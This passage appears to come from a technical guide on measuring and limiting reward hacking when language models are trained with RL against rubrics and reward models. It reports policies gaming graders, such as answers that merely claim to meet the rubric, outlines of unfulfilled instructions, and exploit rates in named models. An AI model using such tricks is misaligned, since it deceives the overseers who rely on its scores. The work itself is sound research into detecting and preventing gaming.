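Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it sees only the prompt. At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and draws ten answers to each prompt. The policy then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer, once with the rubric and once without it:

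gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Suppose the average is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.8 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has then become more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write with it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

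The gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four runs. A high correlation is unsurprising because both rise through most of a run, so the timing of their peaks, which were never more than 100 steps apart, is better evidence. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best for any of the three policy sizes, while stopping at the training grader's peak would have given one 0.45–1.81% below.

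The gap is useful only if the policy writes good answers when it sees the rubric, because those answers serve as the target. In these runs it did, with panel scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine, about twice what the trained policy scored without the rubric. Those scores did not fall during training, so the gap narrowed because the answers written without the rubric improved.

The gap can replace frequent panel grading for deciding when to stop a run, but it is one number for the whole policy, so it can't show which criterion the policy is exploiting. It also can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make a more general argument for outside checks in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They show that the information available during training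 with an imperfect grader is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers the grader accepts, and they use correctness audits to supply what is missing. A developer could measure the gap at every checkpoint and use the panel at only a few.

### Counting all overclaimed criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction. It is the share of all criteria that the training judge credits but a single gold judge rejects, whether the credit is new or old. In the ibuprofen example, if the gold judge agreed with the panel's unanimous verdicts and accepted the painkiller criterion, two of the five criteria (40%) would be overclaimed.

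The overclaim fraction shows how much false credit a policy has accumulated, but it depends on how many criteria the grader credits. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the training judge credited 87.7% of criteria, and 41.5% of all criteria were overclaimed, so 47% of the credits were false (41.5 / 87.7). The judge made the opposite error, denying credit that was due, on only 2.5% of criteria. Yang and colleagues measured this on benchmark prompts whose rubrics were not used in training, so the results show that the policy's habits carried over but not which training criteria taught them.

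They used the measure to test a remedy. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward, so a trick that satisfied one criterion would not increase the reward every time. They scored all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the scores comparable. The table shows average results for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600.

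| Criteria removed | Medical: gold score | Medical: overclaimed | Science: gold score | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so most of the benefit came from scores falling less after their peak. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the average medical score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

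The science result is more convincing than the medical one. Most settings had only one run, but Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The average gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The three-point difference between two runs with the same settings is larger than the medical gain in the table.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which makes dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is independently removed 50% of the time, both are removed only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and removed each group together. This raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, although the largest gain relies on the weaker of the two medical runs just described. Repeated criteria also affect measurement,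 because one trick can produce several false credits.

### Regrading answers that only claim to comply

Some false credit comes from answers that merely assert they have met the rubric. Shan and Shao give the example of a policy that states it has ensured safety without doing the reasoning. Once a developer suspects a particular trick, they can measure it by giving the original grader better instructions.

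Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured false credit criterion by criterion for policies trained on science rubrics. They had prepared the policies for RL in two ways. One policy learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model that was given the rubric and instructed to score as high as possible on it. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's next-token probabilities at each point in them.

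After 600 steps of RL, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or claimed correctness. They found such phrases in 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first policy's answer stated that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and it received full marks. The second policy's answer gave actual formulas and received 0.648.

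The same grader, Qwen3-32B, then regraded the flagged answers with new instructions to ignore claims of compliance and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for the content.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
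| Score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The first policy's score fell by more than half. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the score only from 0.422 to 0.404. The tricks had also weakened the training signal, because for 41% of prompts all eight answers received full marks and the rubric score could not distinguish between them.

The grader re-marked so few of the second policy's honest answers that the policy's small drop doesn't prove the stricter instructions are fair to them. A developer should also regrade a random sample of unflagged answers. If their scores fall, part of the drop comes from stricter grading rather than from removing false credit. The sample may also contain tricks that the search missed.

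In a separate run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer instead of maximising its score. The policy that imitated it later learned a different trick, writing outlines of instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" without carrying them out. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A phrase list built for the first trick could have missed the second, so regrading is best for measuring a known exploit, while a panel can also reveal new ones.

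Shan and Shao propose a check for graders that change during training. The developer keeps a fixed set of answers, scores them on each criterion throughout the run, and calculates 1 minus the correlation between the new scores and the original ones. They have not tested it. If the grader stays the same and marks consistently, the result is zero however much the policy exploits it, so this check can't replace any of the measures above.

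### Grouping criteria when each prompt has its own rubric

As with attack rates, the developer can get useful exploitation rates by pooling similar criteria from different prompts:

1. Sort the criteria by what they require, before looking at the results. The seven types in the table of presence-based and absence-based criteria are a reasonable start. Criteria that recur on many prompts, such as "well organised", can have their own group.
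2. Have a person check a sample of the labels.
3. Divide each criterion's weight by the total weight of its rubric, so that rubrics with larger numbers don't dominate.
4. For each type, add up the weight of the newly credited criteria across all prompts, then the weight of those that the panel unanimously rejects. The second sum divided by the first is the exploitation rate for that type.

The formula above assumes positive weights. If a criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, the policy earns credit when the grader finds that the fault is absent. That credit is false if all the panel members find the fault. For these criteria, the developer uses the absolute value of the weight in the formula.

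Here is a made-up result, with the total newly credited weight scaled to 1,000.

| Type | Newly credited weight | Rejected weight | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Lists several items | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Gives safety advice | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Avoids errors | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 325 | 32.5% |

Specific facts account for the most false credit because there are so many of them, but credit for lists is twice as likely to be false as credit for specific facts. A developer would use the totals to decide which grader to improve and the rates to decide which type deserves less weight. The low rate for safety advice shows only that the advice is present, so safety advice also needs a whole-answer check.

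The overall rate can also rise when no type has become easier to exploit. Suppose facts and lists keep their rates of 30% and 60%, but lists grow from 20% to 60% of new credit. The combined rate for the two rises from 36% to 48%. The separate rates show that the policy now earns a larger share of its new credit from the weaker criteria, and that the grader's treatment of them hasn't changed.

Yang and colleagues' results show that an average can conceal large differences between types of criteria. They grouped the science benchmark's criteria by the benchmark's own labels and measured the share of each type that the gold judge accepted at step 600. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, removing half of the criteria during training raised the rate from 41.9% to 55.9% on criteria that asked for a comparison, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% on those that asked for an example. The gains were largest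 on criteria that a template is least likely to satisfy.

A single pair of checkpoints provides too little data on rare types of criteria, such as those that forbid something. Suppose there are 300 prompts with 26 criteria each, or 7,800 criteria in total. If a tenth of them gain credit between two checkpoints and 5% of those forbid something, that leaves only 39 criteria of this type. Pooling several checkpoints gives a less noisy estimate. Criteria in the same answer often pass or fail together, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, with all their checkpoints, instead of treating each criterion as a separate observation.

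## Why a measurement can fail to predict full training

A developer usually measures gameability on a few hundred prompts, with one version of the grader and limited optimisation. The full run applies far more optimisation, rewards every term at once and may use several versions of the grader. Any of these differences can make a correct measurement a poor predictor of what happens in the full run.

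### Selection noise

A grader with noisy scores looks gameable even if it has no weakness that a policy could exploit, because best-of-n selects responses that score high by chance as well as good ones. For the normally distributed case that Gao and colleagues analysed, a short derivation gives the size of the effect.

Let q be a response's true quality and e the grader's noise, so that the score is s = q + e. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances τ² and σ². The average quality of responses with score s is then s multiplied by the covariance of q and s, and divided by the variance of s. The covariance is τ², because the noise is unrelated to quality, and the variance of s is τ² + σ². Averaging over the selected responses gives:

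expected gold gain = score gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If both variances are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 raises them by 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.50 points, while true quality rises by 1.25 points. The gameability formula divides each gain by its own standard deviation, so it gives 1.77 − 1.25 = 0.52 even though the grader has no exploit for the model to learn.

Scoring the winners a second time separates noise from exploits, because lucky errors don't recur on average but the grader overrates exploits again. The table shows three hypothetical graders whose errors have a total variance of 1, using best-of-16 selection and a true quality variance of 1.

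| Share of error variance that repeats | Gain in first score | Gain after rescoring | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| All | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Without rescoring, the three graders look identical. The drop from the first score to the second measures noise. The remaining gap between the second score and the gold score measures repeatable error, which is the only kind of error a policy can learn to exploit.

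This test needs a grader whose scores vary from call to call, but a learned reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its noise is fixed. The developer can instead reword the winning responses without changing their content, or retrain the reward model with a different random seed. An error that persists after both changes probably depends on a feature that many responses could share. Wen and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is only one source of error in real reward models.

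Selecting the best result also inflates scores later in the analysis. For each reward model it tested in RL, *RewardBench 2* reports the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes the bias.

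The same shrinkage formula applies when a developer picks the least gameable of many terms, with τ² as the variance of true gameability between terms and σ² as the squared standard error of each measurement. If the two are equal, half of the best term's apparent lead over the average is luck.

### Attackers weaker than the final policy

Suppose the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in 100,000 responses. A test that draws 16 responses to each of 128 prompts has 2,048 responses in total, and there is a 2% chance that any of them contains the exploit. A training run of 500 steps with 1,024 responses per step draws 512,000, so the exploit has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once, even if training never makes it more common. Finding no exploits in 2,048 responses shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%, and a rate just under that would still produce about 750 exploits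 during the run.

The policy also becomes more capable as it trains, and may then find exploits it could not find before. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using simulated tasks such as traffic control with deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, behaviour changed suddenly as capability increased. One reward for merging traffic used average speed in place of average journey time. Smaller models let a car join the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving fast. These were small agents trained from scratch, so the capability thresholds where their behaviour changed don't apply directly to language models.

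In Thaman's more recent benchmark, exploit rates don't follow a simple trend from one generation of language models to the next. The rate rose from 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0% for both Claude 4.5 models. Thaman links the differences to the kind of training, because at each of the four developers, the models trained mostly with RL for reasoning had higher exploit rates than those trained more broadly for helpfulness and safety. The comparison is observational, so differences in capability or training data could also explain the gap.

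A newer-generation attacker may be better at solving tasks but less likely to cheat, so the developer should tell it to find exploits or reward it for finding them.

Tests on simpler tasks can also show the right trend in exploit rates but the wrong level. Thaman built chains from both small, simple tasks and the main tasks. Exploit rates grew with chain length in both, but at five steps they averaged 2.3% on the small tasks and 8.1% on the main ones. Every model had a higher exploit rate on the harder tasks, which took a median of 23 tool calls to complete honestly, compared with 12 for the standard ones.

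The type of exploit may also change with capability. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a progression from surface features such as length, through invented reasoning and manipulation of the judge, to tampering with tests and tools. This progression classifies known cases and is not a measured sequence, but it is a good reason to search beyond the exploits that an early policy finds.

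One remedy is to test each important term with several attackers of increasing strength and plot the success rate against strength. The strongest attacker should be at least as capable as the policy is likely to be at the end of training. One useful attacker is a policy already trained with RL on that term alone, since it has had hundreds of thousands of attempts. If the success rate is still rising between the two strongest attackers, the highest measured rate is a lower bound on what a stronger policy could achieve. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a stronger policy could still succeed more often, because sudden changes like those in the traffic task are possible.

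### Does a best-of-n ranking hold under RL?

Best-of-n takes much less compute than RL, so developers would like to use it to rank terms before training with RL. Two studies from 2025 tested many reward models with both methods, and their results conflict.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, worked with 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where the correct answer serves as the gold score. They measured overoptimisation with best-of-n, using up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems. Then they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the gold and proxy scores and calculated:

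γ = area between the gold and proxy curves / area under the gold curve

A γ of 0 means that the proxy tracks the gold score exactly. Across reward models, γ explained over 70% of the variation in the accuracy of policies trained with PPO. It also predicted best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, but that result is close to circular because best-of-64 accuracy is one of the points on the gold curve.

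*RewardBench 2* used broader tasks, including mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. It ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models and PPO with 17 of them, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Neither paper gives a rank correlation between the two kinds of optimisation, but the published scores are enough to calculate one.

| | Kim and colleagues, Mistral policy | Kim and colleagues, Llama policy | *RewardBench 2* |
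|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models with both results | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Best-of-n scores | 26.2–56.2 | 26.6–45.2 | 20.8–56.4 |
| PPO scores | 26.0–30.2 | 25.2–29.4 | 38.0–60.7 |
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

With so few reward models, the correlations are imprecise. Approximate 95% intervals run from 0.53 to 0.97 for the first column and from −0.36 to 0.58 for the last. The PPO scores in the first two columns also lie within about 4 points of each other, and an accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

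Splitting the *RewardBench 2* results into groups explains most of the failure. The policy was Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, good data | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, low benchmark scores | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, data with different prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
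| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row were the best of the 17 with best-of-16, but PPO training with them barely improved on the starting policy, which scored 54.1. These reward models come from the same base model as the policy but from a different branch of later training. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own branch, which might contribute to the gap.

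Among the nine good reward models built from Tulu, the rank correlation between best-of-n and PPO scores is exactly 0. Their PPO scores differ by only 1.2 points, so there was little difference to predict. Adding the three low-scoring models raises the correlation to 0.54. Best-of-n could therefore separate bad reward models from good ones of the same lineage, but it couldn't rank the good ones.

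Lineage can't be the whole explanation, because best-of-n ranked Kim and colleagues' reward models fairly well even though they came from several families, mostly unrelated to the Mistral policy. Those reward models differed greatly in how well they judged mathematics, which makes any ranking easier to reproduce. Both studies used PPO with a KL penalty, so neither shows whether the ranking would hold under strong optimisation.

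The statistic that best predicts training also depends on the optimiser. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a reward model benchmark. Some counted a problem as correct only if the right answers beat all the wrong ones, and others averaged over every pair of a right and a wrong answer. The strict score predicted best-of-n well but PPO less well. Best-of-n uses only the top response, whereas PPO also learns from the scores of ordinary responses. The designs that tracked γ most closely weren't the best at predicting PPO either. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results.

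The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of score. A design that compared short human solutions with longer ones from GPT-4 explained 3% of the variation in γ for the Mistral policy, while a design with three right and three wrong answers from a mix of models explained 94%. Both designs tested the same reward models, so a developer who got the first result could easily have blamed the reward models for the poor prediction.

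In other studies, the transfer to full training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a more robust reward model led to better RL, with responses 40% shorter and a win rate 7% higher on a public benchmark. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) tested reward models for tasks with images and video. Under GRPO, two of four configurations ended in reward hacking. In one, the policy answered everything with exclamation marks, and in the other, the policy's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A reward model that compared several responses at once avoided the problem.

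*Whether or Where?* (2026) studies the narrower question of how well a score's ranking matches true quality within a fixed pool of responses. RL replaces that pool during training, so a ranking that was right for the old responses may be wrong for the new ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a full training run as the most reliable test and uses cheaper tasks only to predict its result, because a full run for every candidate would cost too much.

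A developer can take the same approach with terms, using best-of-n to screen all of them and reject the worst, then running RL on three or four. These should include two that best-of-n ranks far apart and two that it ranks close together. If RL reverses the order of the pair ranked far apart, the best-of-n ranking isn't safe to use. For learned terms, *RewardBench 2* recommends reusing the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on the developer's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

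### Terms that change one another's effect

A term that passes every test on its own may still be gamed in the composite if another term rewards the same shortcut. In the bug-fixing example, a confident invented explanation raises both the helpfulness score and the score for explaining the cause. Either bonus alone might be too small for such explanations to become common during training, but the two add up. Conversely, Kim and Seo's length and relevance features failed alone but worked together, because each limited the damage the other could do.

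A simple model shows how large these effects can be under light optimisation. Take two terms, a and b, scale both to a standard deviation of 1, and add them with equal weight. Let ρ stand for correlation and g for the gold score. If all the scores are normally distributed, selecting on the sum raises the gold score in proportion to its correlation with the sum:

ρ(g, a + b) = [ρ(g, a) + ρ(g, b)] / √(2 + 2ρ(a, b))

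Suppose that two reward terms, a and b, each have a correlation of 0.5 with the gold score. Best-of-16 on either term raises the gold score by 0.88 standard deviations. Best-of-16 on their sum raises it by 1.25 if the terms are uncorrelated, but only 0.93 if their correlation is 0.8, because b then mostly repeats a's errors. Suppose instead that b is uncorrelated with the gold score but has a correlation of −0.6 with a, as a length penalty might with a reward model that favours long answers. Selecting on b alone then doesn't raise the gold score, but adding b to a increases the gain from 0.88 to 0.99.

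This model can't produce a fall in the gold score, so it says nothing about heavy optimisation. A two-by-two test covers that case. The developer trains four policies, one with neither term, one with each term alone and one with both. All four runs keep the remaining terms of the composite at their planned weights. The interaction is:

interaction = gold(both) − gold(first only) − gold(second only) + gold(neither)

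These made-up results, in standard deviations of the gold score, show what the two kinds of interaction look like.

| Run | Helpfulness score and "explains the cause" | Reward model that favours length and a length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First term only | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second term only | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Both | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | −0.9 | 1.3 |

Single-term tests would approve both terms in the first pair and reject both in the second, which is the wrong decision each time.

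Adding a second term makes the total reward larger, and with a fixed KL penalty, a larger reward lets the policy move further from its starting point. The run with both terms could then look worse only because it was optimised harder, so the four policies must be compared at the same KL divergence from the starting point.

The interaction is also noisy. It combines four results, so its standard error is twice that of a single run. In the rubric dropout experiment, two medical runs with the same settings ended about 3 points apart. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points between runs, though two runs give only a crude estimate. An interaction measured with one run per cell would then have a standard error of 4.4 points, or 2.2 with four seeds per cell.

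Ten terms form 45 pairs, and testing them all with four seeds per cell would take too many RL runs. Best-of-n can narrow the list. Once each term has scored every response in the pool, the developer can add any two sets of scores and look up the gold scores of the responses that win under the sum. This requires no further sampling and usually little further grading. Only pairs that show a large interaction under best-of-n, or that have an obvious reason to interact, need to be tested with RL. Moskovitz and colleagues' joint surface describes a single pair more fully but takes more runs.

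### Measurements that expire

Graders change during a project. A company may update the model behind a judge, someone may edit the judge's instructions, and developers often retrain reward models on new responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As a remedy, it proposes feeding the policy's internal representations to the reward model during training, so that the reward model can adjust continuously as the policy changes. A gameability measurement of such a grader applies only to the version tested.

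A grader can improve when it changes during training. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the retrained reward model held up better in the fourth round than the original had in the first, so a first-round measurement would have been too pessimistic by then. However, Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other can converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

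A measurement can become outdated even if the grader stays the same. The judges in Wang's mathematics experiment did not change, but they accepted far more wrong answers as the policy trained.

Rescoring a fixed set of answers, as Shan and Shao propose, can reveal that the grader has changed, especially if the set includes every known exploit and some good answers. If credit for the exploits rises or credit for the good answers falls, the term needs a new test. To check whether the policy has changed, the developer has to draw fresh responses from the current checkpoint and compare the term's scores on them with the gold scores.

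It helps to decide in advance when a measurement will expire. It should expire if the grader, its instructions, the starting policy or the mix of prompts changes, or if training takes the policy beyond the largest KL divergence reached in the test.

### A minimum design

RL takes the most compute. Each PPO run in *RewardBench 2* took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, so running three seeds for each of ten terms would take about 23,000 GPU-hours. The following design therefore uses best-of-n for every term and RL for only a few.

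1. **Budgets:** Measure every term at n = 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one pool of responses, and score the winners twice. For the three or four terms chosen for RL, train past the KL that the full run is likely to reach.
2. **Seeds:** Run RL at least three times per term with different random seeds. Repeat any step that writes a rubric or trains a reward model, because its outcome varies too.
3. **Intervals:** Give a 95% interval for every gain and attack rate. For best-of-n, resample whole prompts. For RL, use the variation between seeds, because adding prompts can't reduce it.
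4. **Attackers:** Use at least two attackers of different strength, the stronger being the best available, and reward or instruct them to find exploits. Report the number of attempts.
5. **Pairs:** Compute the interaction of every pair from the best-of-n pool, and run the two-by-two test on the largest.
6. **Expiry:** Record the versions of the grader, policy and gold score, and the largest KL tested.

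If the gold gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, three seeds give a 95% interval of ±0.50, which is too wide to separate most terms. Five seeds narrow it to ±0.25. If the variation is similar for all terms, the developer can estimate it from all the terms' runs together. With four terms and three seeds each, this narrows each term's interval to ±0.27.

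## Turning measured gameability into weights

A developer who finds that a term is easy to game can repair it, lower its weight, cap it, make it a pass-or-fail condition, or remove it from the reward and only monitor it. The choice depends on why the term can be gamed and whether any other term covers the same quality.

### Matching the response to the weakness

Repair is best when someone can identify the fault and fix it with little effort, for example by rewriting a criterion that red-teaming showed to be loosely worded. Repair improves the term itself, while the other responses only limit the damage.

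Lowering a term's weight makes sense when its gains are partly real and nobody knows how to fix the term. The exploit still works, but it adds less reward. Rubric Dropout has a similar effect, because an exploit adds no reward at steps where its criterion is missing. With GRPO, a lower weight may not help at all on prompts where the other terms give every response the same score.

A cap works well for a term that is accurate but useful only up to a point. The developer replaces the score with the smaller of the score and a limit, ideally near the term's proxy point. The criterion "lists side effects" might give credit for the first three side effects and none for the rest. A cap does not prevent false credit below the limit. It applies to each response separately, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues' changing weights held the policy's average score at a target.

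A pass-or-fail condition sets the whole reward to zero unless the response passes. It suits a requirement that nothing else can make up for, such as keeping a patient's records private, provided the grader is hard to fool. If the grader is easy to fool, the condition increases the reward for gaming it. Suppose a stock disclaimer satisfies a safety check worth 0.5 points. If passing the check instead becomes a condition for earning the other 2 points, the disclaimer is worth 2 points rather than 0.5.

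Thresholds can also favour gaming over improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who must reach a cut-off score and can either improve or cheat. Some people whose starting score is above a certain level prefer to cheat because it takes less effort, even though cheating might fail and improving would certainly let them reach the cut-off.

A term that tracks quality on ordinary responses but fails under optimisation is better suited to monitoring than to the reward. If it is left out of the reward, its score stays informative for longer because training does not optimise it directly. A developer who uses the score to choose among many checkpoints is still optimising it, but only weakly.

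### Weak terms that nothing else can replace

The main argument against removing a weak term is that it may be the only one covering an important quality. Without it, the other terms may reward responses that sacrifice that quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, shows how little a reward may change when a response has a fault that no term covers. The study edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade such tests, while paraphrasing an answer changed it by about 1 point.

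To measure what a weak term contributes, the developer can train one policy with it and one without it, then compare gold scores for the quality the term covers. Suppose 40% of the credit from a safety check is false, but the gold safety score rises by 0.2 standard deviations when the check is included. Without it, the score falls by 0.5 because the helpfulness model gives higher scores to answers that go along with risky requests. The check is then worth keeping until a better one is available. Adding a second weak check may also help if it makes different errors, since a trick that passes one will often fail the other.

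### A toy model of the best weight

A simple model shows how far to lower a weight. Suppose a system can raise a term's score by real improvement, e, or by gaming, m, and that both raise it equally. Real improvement costs k·e²/2 and gaming costs c·m²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the term's weight is w, the system maximises:

w·(e + m) − k·e²/2 − c·m²/2

The system improves until the cost of one more unit, k·e, equals the reward for it, w, and it games until c·m equals w. It therefore chooses e = w/k and m = w/c. Only real improvement is worth anything to the developer, at b per unit, so the value net of both costs is:

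V(w) = b·w/k − w²/2k − w²/2c

This is highest when b/k = w/k + w/c, which gives:

w = b·c / (c + k)

The table sets b and k to 1 and varies the cost of gaming.

| Cost of gaming, c | Best weight | Real improvement | Gaming | Rise in score | Net value at the best weight | Net value at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
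| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

At the best weight, the score rises by the same amount in every row, so the increase doesn't show which term is easy to game. Net value falls to zero at twice the best weight. For the term with c = 0.25, any weight above 0.4 is therefore worse than leaving the term out. Setting the weight too low loses at most the term's benefit.

The fraction c/(c + k) is also the share of the score gain that is real, so the best weight is b times that share, which a developer can measure. For a rubric criterion, the real share is 1 minus the exploitation rate. Under the weak grader in the medical pilot run, where the rate reached 65%, the criteria would get 35% of their full weight, compared with about 80% under the strong grader. For a reward model, the real share is the gold gain divided by the gain the reward model predicted, once both are on the same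 scale.

The model can also include a harm h from each unit of gaming, which changes the best weight to (b·c − h·k)/(c + k). With h = 0.5 and b = k = 1, the weight for c = 4 falls from 0.8 to 0.7. For c = 0.25 the weight is negative, so the developer should remove or repair the term.

### Where training breaks the assumptions

The model assumes that the difficulty of gaming, c, is fixed. But a policy may take a long time to find an exploit and then repeat it with almost no effort. A weight of 0.8 is right while c is 4, but if c then drops to 0.25, the same weight gives a net value of −0.8. The difficulty of real improvement, k, also varies between prompts. If c is 1 and k rises from 1 on an easy prompt to 4 on a hard one, the real share falls from 50% to 20%. A developer should therefore measure the real share late in a pilot run and on hard prompts, not just at the start.

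It is also unclear what the costs correspond to. People spend time and effort on gaming, but the nearest equivalent for a policy is the distance it has to move from its starting point. A KL penalty discourages that movement, and without one, nothing stops the policy at m = w/c. GRPO complicates this further because it divides by the spread of scores. Without a KL penalty, multiplying every weight by ten therefore changes nothing, and only the ratios between weights matter.

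The discount also depends on counting the cost of gaming as a loss. If gaming did no harm and the developer ignored its cost, the best weight would be b, however much gaming took place. Finally, the model treats terms separately, although real terms interact. Its formula is a reasonable way to decide which weights to cut most, but the exact values need testing in a full run.

### Paying people to game one input at a time

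The closest real test of setting weights this way comes from economics. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied a problem for lenders in Kenya, who use apps to decide who gets credit based on how people use their phones. Borrowers learn which habits raise their limits and change their behavior to match. The researchers built a similar app that paid cash instead of making loans, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it.

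The experiment had three stages:

1. In control weeks, the app recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it.
2. In other weeks, it paid each person for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as sending texts, at a randomly chosen rate. The change in behaviour showed how costly it was to manipulate.
3. Finally, it paid people according to a formula that predicted a characteristic such as income or intelligence from several behaviours. Some people saw the formula and others didn't.

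The researchers also used focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and they discussed such methods with every participant. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers, and it serves the same purpose as testing a reward term against a strong attacker.

Their model of manipulation matches the gaming half of the toy model. In both, a person shifts a behaviour by its weight divided by its cost. The costs differed so much that payment changed how much people texted 49 times as strongly as it changed how many people they called during working hours, although the estimate for texting was imprecise. The researchers then chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. The table shows the weights for predicting income, taken from a later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

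| Behaviour | Cost of manipulation | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjustment cut the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls made by 13%. It also moved some weight to evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate. Before anyone gamed the formulas, the adjusted one had a typical error of $3.58, compared with $3.57 for the unadjusted one.

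The adjusted formulas lost less accuracy than the standard ones when people knew how they worked. Revealing the formula made the standard ones 23% less accurate (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the adjusted ones 9.3% less accurate (4.2 points). The paper's original version gave 23% and about 8%, and a 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% and 6%. The adjusted formulas did better in all three versions, but the exact figures depend on the analysis.

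The experiment tests only part of the toy model. As Björkegren and colleagues point out, their model leaves out changes that improve the outcome itself, such as when a student raises a test score by studying. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so every response to the payments counted as gaming. The researchers also chose weights to predict accurately, not to encourage improvement.

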